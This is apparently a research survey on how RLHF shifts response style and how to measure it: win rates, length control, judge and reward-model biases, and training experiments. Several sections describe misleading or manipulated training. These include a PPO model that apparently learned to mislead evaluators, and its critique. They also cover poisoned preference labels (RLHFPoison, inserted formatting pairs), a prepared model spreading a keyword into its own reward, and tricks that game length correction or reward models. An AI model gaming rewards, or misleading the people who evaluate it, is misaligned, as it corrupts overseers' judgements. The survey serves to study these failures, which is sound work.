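KL divergence measures how much two policies differ but not in what way, so a value of 0.16 could equally come from synonyms or new facts. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and raised its weight to 0.5, the average shift fell from 4.7 points to 2.3, and beneficial changes shrank along with harmful ones. Calculating KL also requires the policies' token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models.

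### Win rates and length control

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. It measures overall appeal, so two models can differ greatly in style and still each win half the comparisons.

Asking a model to be more concise or more detailed can also change its win rate considerably. AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to judge answers to 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT-4 model for either concise or detailed answers and compared them with the same model's standard answers. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

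Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms describe the overall strength of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. To get the *length-controlled win rate*, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions. This narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers to 41.9% to 51.6%, and the model rankings matched human votes on Chatbot Arena more closely.

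The length correction can be gamed too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The score rose from 3.7 to 25.9 because the regression attributed the cut answers' poor results to their length. Constraining the length coefficient lowered the score to 12.2.

Length control doesn't adjust for other style features unless the regression includes them. *WorldPM* (2025) controlled for both length and Markdown in its evaluations and found that length mattered more, though controlling for both worked best. Such adjustments can change which policy ranks first. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a policy trained by DPO on labels from the Skywork reward model had the highest raw win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, 55.1%, but lost 4.8 points under style control. A policy trained on labels from written criteria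 gained 2.8 points and finished first with 57.0%. The change was smaller in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), where the score of a model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 20.40 to 17.30 on hard prompts after length control.

A simpler approach than the regression is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) kept pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs in each test. Its improved reward model won 52% to 58% of these comparisons. With so few pairs, the standard error is three to five percentage points, so the lowest of these results could easily be chance.

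### Prompts, samples and seeds

The clean policy's 20% comes from 500 answers, and another 500 prompts would give a slightly different share. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent answers, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 1.8 points here and gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. The 25-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points if the two policies had answered different prompts.

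Giving both policies the same prompts usually reduces the noise in the comparison. Both are likely to use bullets when asked for a packing list, for example, and subtracting one result from the other prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 points before an unpaired test detects the difference. Pairing the results and averaging several answers per question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

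Sampling several answers per prompt can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts make 5,000 answers, for which the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. But if the prompt alone determines whether an answer has bullets, the nine extra answers add no information, and the standard error is still 1.8 points, about three times as large. *Clustered* standard errors correct for this by treating the answers to one prompt as a group. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times those from the simple formula.

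*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against reducing variance by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. Lowering it could also distort measurements of style, because a model that uses bullets 45% of the time on some prompt might never use them there at temperature zero.

Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. PPO runs with different random seeds sample different responses, and these early differences affect later updates. Suppose five clean runs end with bullet rates of 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. The difference between two such runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. A drift of 25 points would be easy to distinguish from this variation, but a drift of 5 points would not, even with a million test prompts.

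Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The equivalent test for drift compares two clean-trained models that differ only in their random seed.

A claim that a score has not drifted also needs a margin, the smallest change that would count as drift. Elcock and colleagues called a score equivalent to its baseline only if the data ruled out a change of 5 points or more, and otherwise labelled it shifted or indeterminate. With 500 unpaired answers per policy and rates near 20%, two scores would pass a standard test of this kind only if the observed difference were less than about 0.8 points.

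### Judges with tastes of their own

Many drift measures rely on a language model as judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, so a judge with no preference would score zero. GPT-4o scored 0.10, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.76. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Preferences on length varied more. Llama and the Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. These are older models and the human sample is tiny, but the judges clearly differed in their preferences.

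Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay constant. That holds fairly well when the judge only labels a feature. If the judge detects 90% of bulleted answers and mislabels 5% of plain ones as bulleted, a true drift of 25 points would be measured as about 21, but the judge would not show drift where there was none.

A judge's preference for bullets does not cancel out of a win rate when the two policies differ in how often they use bullets. Suppose two policies give equally good answers, but the first uses bullets in 20% of them and the second in 45%. If the judge always picks the bulleted answer when only one has bullets, and otherwise picks at random, the second policy gets a win rate of 62.5%, which looks like an improvement in quality.

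### How missing text passed for learned deception

The choice of baseline mattered in a PPO experiment on persuasion, which concerns content more than style. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They then used PPO to train it against a reward model. One version of the reward model was trained on general chat preferences, and another on human judgements of such arguments.

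Wen and colleagues used the model before RL as their baseline. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. With the general reward model, PPO raised their approval by 9.4 points but barely improved correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the other reward model, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Wen and colleagues concluded that a standard RLHF pipeline had made the model better at misleading people, though nobody had intended it.

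Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but came to dispute it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reproduced the rise in reward without a rise in accuracy, then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

One explanation is in the original code, which cut the passages given to the policy from an average of about 5,000 tokens to roughly a tenth of that. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Because the policy usually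 could not work out the answer either, training could mainly improve persuasiveness.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B because it accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training for a higher reward made the model more truthful. Its accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

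Another run kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn the right answers, but it does not fully explain the original decline. The change of model or instructions must have mattered too, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the missing text in their summary.

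The re-examination covers one of three settings, with single runs and no human evaluators. It did not test the version with the other reward model or a programming task in which about a third of the prompts were truncated. The original team argues that the missing text is realistic because people short of time cannot check long documents. They add that judges in earlier research had not read the whole story either, but those judges had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

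The evaluators did make mistakes, but the re-examination undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF caused them. Training the same model with the same PPO procedure on complete stories would have tested that claim directly. The corrected run comes close to that test, but it used a new model and new instructions.

Style experiments run the same risk. If rewriting prompts in slang makes them longer and the program cuts off the end, the policy may not receive part of the request. An experimenter who doesn't check the text the models receive could then mistake a response to missing information for a response to slang.

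### When a change of style is a fault

A drift of 25 points shows that the slang changed the policy, but not that the bullets made the answers worse. Researchers disagree about how much style matters. Critics of early RLHF dismissed it as style transfer. Lambert responds in *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook, that style cannot be neatly separated from information. He notes that retelling familiar material well can produce a bestseller, and he credits the Llama 3 chat models' success with human voters to their more succinct and clever style.

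Evidence from professional work gives his case some support. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 30 legal tasks whose scoring criteria award points for structure and style as well as substance. They also revised the formatting of their sample answers twice to meet a senior lawyer's expectations. If a client needs a checklist, an essay is worse work even if it includes every fact.

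Lambert accepts much of the critics' argument. He uses "chattiness" for the drift towards long answers full of Markdown, emojis and bullets, and says that many developers took it much too far. Their models rose on leaderboards scored by AI judges but did not improve as much with human voters. He also cites the developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models, who reported that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

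The reply to Lambert is that readers do value form, but quick comparisons may not measure how much. Lambert himself says that longer answers can feel more thorough to people who judge them quickly. Agreement between raters does not resolve this doubt, because they may be relying on the same surface cues, as Yang and colleagues point out.

Training can also exaggerate a reasonable preference. Suppose the idealised policy from the odds formula starts with bullets in 20% of its answers, and $\beta = 0.5$. A reward model that matched the 57% preference of Soumik's annotators would raise that share to about 31%. One that matched a judge choosing the formatted answer 90% of the time would raise it to 95%. A 31% share might suit most readers, but at 95% even people who prefer plain prose would get bullets in nearly every answer.

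Judging whether a shift away from the clean-trained baseline is an improvement requires evidence about what readers prefer, since the clean policy may itself use too many bullets or too few. Such evidence could come from readers' choices between minimal-edit pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ in only one feature of style. If readers choose bullets for packing lists and plain prose for condolence notes, a drift toward bullets improves the packing lists but makes the condolence notes worse.

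## Tests of reward models with restyled text

An experimenter can restyle a response and compare a reward model's scores for the two versions without training a policy. Such tests take little enough compute to run on dozens of reward models. They show which styles a reward model scores higher if the restyling preserves the meaning, which is hard to guarantee.

### Removing one feature at a time

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had several open chat models answer real users' prompts. For each of six features, they picked out answers that had the feature and made minimal edits to remove it, which gave 200 pairs per feature. Seven models then chose between the two versions in each pair. Counting a tie as half a win, a model with no preference would choose the version with the feature about 50% of the time.

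| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Openings such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
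| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

Every model except Zephyr favoured bold text, but their results for emojis varied widely. Training against FsfairX would tend to encourage bold text and discourage emojis, while training against Skywork-Critic would tend to encourage both. Zephyr's figure for lists is unreliable, because the detailed breakdown of wins and losses gives a different figure, 82%.

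OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

A small difference in reward can produce a high win rate. Numerical scores almost never tie, so if bold text added only 0.01 to every answer's score, the bold version would win every comparison. GPT-4 Turbo, which could choose a tie, rated 19% of the bold pairs as ties and preferred the plain version in 1%. The formula for the optimal policy depends on the size of the gap between scores, which these percentages don't measure.

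### Style against correctness

A reward model's bias toward elaborate answers does more damage if it can outweigh a factual error. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, above that of the correct answer.

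The full benchmark has 1,327 prompts on general chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, usually in detail and in Markdown. It then removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. For the chat prompts, the concise answers average 40 tokens, while the plain detailed answers average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong.

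Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the benchmark, a comparison counts as easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
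| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward had the highest overall accuracy, but it and 12 others in the top 20 ranked the wrong answer first in more than half of the hard comparisons. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, which suggests that it leans towards shorter, plainer answers.

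Style mattered most where the reward models were worst at detecting errors. Skywork-Reward's accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Its average over all three difficulty levels was 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code, compared with 95.7% on safety, where one answer typically refuses and the other complies. This fits the earlier argument that an easily detected feature has more influence when the reward model measures quality poorly.

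Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only on safety.

These scores are for reward models from 2024 and are now out of date. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) tested six somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Skywork reward models. It used GPT-4o to write opposing answers to 24 questions about values, such as whether family is important, and to rewrite them in 16 styles that varied in verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. With no information about the user, the models tended to favour verbose and confident answers. When given both a user's values and preferred style, they tended to choose the answer that matched the style if the two conflicted.

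That conflict is milder than the one in RM-Bench, because neither answer is factually wrong and reward models in ordinary RLHF do not receive a profile of the user. In 2026, Soumik reported that several language-model judges strongly preferred Markdown, which also suggests that the problem had not disappeared, although those judges date from 2025 or earlier.

### The same change to both answers

*reWordBench* mostly changes both answers in a pair in the same way and checks whether the reward model still ranks the better one first. A change that added the same amount to every score would not change the rankings, so a fall in accuracy means that the effect differs between answers.

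The benchmark applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The evaluation covered ten of the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven of them output a score, and three output a preference.

Putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers, or adding spaces around the punctuation, changed accuracy by at most four points. Paraphrasing with Llama 3 70B lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a reader would not notice, reduced most models' accuracy to between 51% and 63%.

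Another test changed only the format of the answers. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right answer always puts its result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". Swapping these formats cut one Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, but left InternLM's at about 95%. The Skywork model had apparently learned to treat the box as a sign of correctness.

Accuracy fell below chance mainly when the changes were designed to mislead. When the experimenters added the comment "bad" to each line of correct Python code and "good" to each line of incorrect code, eight of the ten models fell below 50%, and one of those fell to 10%. When every line of both programs had the comment "bad", nine of the ten models kept an accuracy of at least 88%. The lowest scores therefore show that explicit claims about quality can mislead reward models, but they provide little evidence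 about the effects of bold text or length.

The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chooses a reward model by its RewardBench score may therefore not get the one that handles unfamiliar wording best.

### A reward model and its own training data

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied how a reward model scored the preference pairs it had been trained on. The study used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and two versions of a small OpenAssistant reward model, from before and after training on that dataset.

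GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended ones, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to the score:

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for the effect of the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the feature's *imprint*. Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Preference training can therefore weaken a stylistic bias as well as strengthen one. The 0.81 may overstate the reward for eloquence itself, because eloquent answers may also be better in ways that the other labels don't cover.

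After training, the reward model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of the pairs, which Revel and colleagues call *alignment resistance*. In 8% of all pairs, the model ranked the texts correctly before training but not after. Doubtful labels probably explain part of the 26%. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both times, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times.

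Revel and colleagues then had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but not the meaning. The reward model ranked 74% of these pairs correctly before the rewrite and 71% after. Of the five features they checked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error were 1.13 times as high when the chosen text became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected text became more positive. (The paper's prose attributes the second figure to chosen texts, but the coefficient is for rejected ones.) These effects are small, and they come from one reward model with 435 million parameters.

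### Human and model preferences for the same features

A reward model that favours lists may be correctly predicting what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing people's and models' preferences on the same pairs of responses. The study covered five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), with 100 questions for each, and tested four reward models and three language-model judges. Three people voted on each pair.

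People and reward models agreed most about structure. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Reward models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, but people chose it only 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% and 20.9% of the time, respectively. The judges chose sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose them slightly less often than people did.

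Human preferences can look very different in natural data. Zhang and colleagues found that in nearly 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers were on average 20% longer than the rejected ones. The difference was 36% in comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval. Longer answers in natural data often contain more information, whereas those in the controlled pairs mostly just had more words. People may therefore like longer answers for their content but still dislike padding, and a reward model trained on natural data can easily fail to learn the difference.

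Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that training exaggerates weak patterns in the data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The trained models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but part of that increase arises because a reward model always chooses the answer it scores higher. A Bradley–Terry model that had learned the 65.5% rate exactly would score the structured answer 0.64 points higher, so it would choose that answer every time if the two were otherwise equal. The evidence of a fault is stronger for length and jargon. People mostly rejected the padded version while the reward models mostly chose it, and the reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did.

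The reward models also disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of individual pairs. Some of that disagreement reflects uncertainty among the voters. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among voters for length, but their measure counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so it cannot fall below 67%. The voters were unanimous on only about one in six length pairs. The overall rates are therefore more informative than the verdicts on single pairs.

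### Whether the edits kept the meaning

All these results depend on how well the edits isolated style, and the papers checked this with varying strictness. For some of its automatic changes, reWordBench required a similarity of at least 0.7 between numerical representations of the original and altered text. For paraphrases, it relied on an instruction to keep the meaning and on small manual checks. In one of its examples, software that converted an answer to speech and back to text changed "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark". Revel and colleagues also measured text similarity, and analysed only pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same after rewriting.

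In RM-Bench, human annotators checked the facts in the chat answers and automatic tests checked the code and mathematics, but these checks came before the restyling. A summary of about 40 tokens could leave out the error in the long answer, and the benchmark would then penalise a reward model for a reasonable choice.

A rewriting model may also improve an answer's grammar or tone while adding the feature. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Accidental improvements should then appear in both. The method does not stop GPT-4o from adding content along with the feature. In one of their examples, the longer answer about exercise gains the advice to train for at least 30 minutes a day. In another, the vague answer is also a list of eight labelled topics, so a preference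 for it could be due to its structure.

Their structure result is also open to doubt. In the paper's appendix, the instruction listed for removing structure is actually one for GPT-4o to remove flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the experiment used that instruction, the 89.5% would not measure a preference for structure.

Zhang and colleagues removed links, which can also remove a source that the reader might want. Bolding is easier to remove without changing the content, so the preference for it is among the most secure of these findings. In Ghate and colleagues' study, people checked a core set of the answers and judged 98.6% of them valid. The study kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 could identify the intended style and values perfectly, so its test favours obvious differences.

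### From a biased score to a biased policy

How much PPO exploits a reward model's bias depends on how often the policy already writes in the favored style and on the KL penalty. Suppose that padding added 0.19 to every answer's score, as it did for the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat. By the odds formula, training to the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the share of padded answers to 63% if it started at 20%, but to 6% if it started at 1%. With $\beta = 0.5$, a share of 20% would rise to 27%.

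The tests also use texts that the experimenters chose. A policy may rarely write anything like GPT-4o's restyled answers, and during training it may develop a habit that the reward model favors but no benchmark includes. A test on a fixed set of answers can therefore miss the bias that matters most in a particular training run.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that RM-Bench scores predict how trained policies behave. They examined four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and four policies trained against them using PPO with the same settings. Reward models that did better on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons produced policies whose benchmark scores depended less on length and Markdown. The evidence is limited because there were only four policies and the datasets differed in much besides style.

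Across tasks in mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues tested this link more directly by adding a format bias to a reward model and then training policies against that model.

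## Training runs that change the style of responses

### A reward for length alone

PPO can raise a model's win rate even when the reward ignores quality altogether. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is 1 when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. Singhal and colleagues set $L$ above the starting model's average length, so the policy could increase its reward just by writing longer answers.

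The experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and three datasets. WebGPT has questions that call for long answers, with human preference labels. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels based on upvotes. RLCD has conversations, with preference pairs that a model wrote when told to be more or less helpful. The experiments also included ordinary PPO on each dataset, with a reward model trained on the preference pairs. For 500 prompts, simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

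| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no RL | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the one- or two-point gaps between the learned reward and the length reward could easily be due to chance.

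The annotators' preference for long answers cannot fully explain the win rates, so training for length must also have changed the content. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused the change in content. Repetitive padding is improbable under the reference policy, so the penalty discourages it and favors lengthening answers with descriptive detail. On RLCD, removing the penalty lengthened answers from 98 to 163 tokens and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%, which fits this explanation, but on Stack removing it made almost no difference.

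The learned reward models also rewarded length heavily. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. Gains within bins, where answers were about equally long, made up 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer answers. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few of the starting model's answers were as long as the trained policy's. The share rose to 15% with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together.

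The longer answer won only 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT's preference data, but the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among eight answers to the same prompt. The reward model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, so it had learned little about quality that could offset the effect of length on its scores.

### A few hundred reformatted pairs

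Zhang and colleagues used a learned reward model and changed the preference data it was trained on. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models, and deleted every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so an addition of 0.7% was at most about 500 pairs.

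A reward model trained on each mixture then chose between formatted and unformatted versions of 200 answers for each feature:

| Added pairs | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the rise from 51.0% to 77.5% for lists is far larger than chance would produce. The 57.5% for bold without any added pairs is less certain because it is about two standard errors above 50%.

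As few as 500 pairs can have this effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so nothing else can predict the label. The rest of the data contains no formatted answers, and therefore no counterexamples. The same 500 pairs would probably matter less in ordinary preference data, where bulleted answers sometimes lose to better plain ones. The test pairs also came from the same editing process as the added pairs, so the learned preference appears as strong as it can.

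Zhang and colleagues next trained policies against these reward models, first with offline DPO, in which the starting model writes all the answers before training begins. The chat version of Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst answers to each prompt. The experiment compared four reward models: the baseline without added pairs, one biased towards bold text, one biased towards lists and one biased towards both.

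All four policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model, including the policy trained with the baseline reward model, whose training data contained no formatted answers. Therefore, only the formatting that the other three policies used beyond the baseline policy's level can be attributed to the added pairs. The policy trained with the reward model biased towards both features used more of both than the baseline policy did.

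Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples from the preference data does not stop a policy from drifting towards formatting. The baseline reward model may have slightly preferred bold text, as its 57.5% suggests. Alternatively, the starting model's formatted answers may have been its better ones, in which case rewarding quality would also have increased the use of bullets. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The starting model used bold text in about 43% of its answers and lists in about 57%, which left plenty of room for either rate to change.

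*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) contains a more recent sign of the same amplification. After DPO with an ordinary reward model, sample answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. These are individual examples, so they do not establish how often the change occurs.

### What PPO did with the biased reward model

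For PPO, Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning and formatted its answers much less. They used the reward model biased towards both features, which chose bold 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. They compared PPO with offline DPO and with iterative DPO, which is an online method. In each of three rounds of iterative DPO, the current policy writes new answers and the reward model ranks them.

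| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Bold text is the clearest example of why sampling new answers during training could matter. A rate of 0.37% means that about three of the answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts contained bold text. Offline DPO learns from the starting model's answers, so its pairs contained almost no bold text to reinforce. PPO and iterative DPO keep sampling from the changing policy, so once bold text becomes slightly more common, the next batch contains more of it to reward.

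Zhang and colleagues attribute the stronger drift to online training, but the methods also differed in how strongly they constrained the policy. The KL coefficient was 0.1 for DPO and initially 0.01 for PPO. Iterative DPO replaced its reference policy with the latest model in every round, so it never penalised the total distance from the original model. Either difference could have increased formatting even without fresh samples.

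The experiment also lacks a PPO policy trained against the baseline reward model. Zhang and colleagues list two policies that other teams trained from the same starting model, using more preference data and no deliberately added formatting pairs. The PPO policy used bold in 7.9% of its answers and lists in 57.4%, while the iterative DPO policy used bold in 41.5% and lists in 48.7%. Zhang's own PPO policy used bold in more of its answers than the other PPO policy, as expected from the added pairs, but used lists in fewer. Zhang's iterative DPO policy used bold in fewer answers than its counterpart, even though its reward model had been deliberately biased towards bold. PPO clearly increased formatting in this experiment, but how much of the increase came from the added pairs is unknown.

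A developer who looked only at the win rate would have considered these policies an improvement, because PPO nearly tripled it. The win rate was adjusted for length but not for bold text or lists.

Another experiment, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), did include a PPO model trained on clean data for comparison. Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on 5% of the preference pairs in a safety dataset so that longer answers won, in one version only for questions beginning with "How". The LLaMA-7B policy from that version wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 70.15% of the "How" questions and 54.37% of the others. In a separate run, they swapped labels to favour exclamation marks, which then appeared in 76.31% of answers, compared with 1.70% for the clean model. They picked pairs that would have a large effect, so accidental labelling errors at the same rate would probably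 have less effect.

### A keyword that accompanies better answers

In all these experiments, the reward or the altered labels directly favoured a style. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied a case in which the labels reflect only quality, but a style spreads because the model's better answers happen to have it. The model being trained usually writes the answers that labellers compare, so its habits can affect the reward that later trains it.

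The feature Hahm and colleagues used in their main experiment was frequent use of the word "AI", whatever the topic. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer, about equally often, to prompts containing a certain common phrase. One kind was accurate, safe and full of the word "AI". The other avoided the word and was very bad, even telling users to do harmful things. The prompts came from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, where about 20% of prompts contain the phrase. After this fine-tuning, "AI" appeared in 42.4% of answers to prompts with the phrase and in 11.8% of answers to other prompts.

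The remaining steps followed the usual pipeline. The prepared model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair for training the reward model.

Hahm and colleagues ran PPO with two random seeds. On 500 test prompts, PPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00, although only about a fifth of the prompts contained the phrase. DPO also raised the share to 1.00, while best-of-N sampling with sixteen samples raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The win rate against the prepared model rose along with the bias rate under all three methods.

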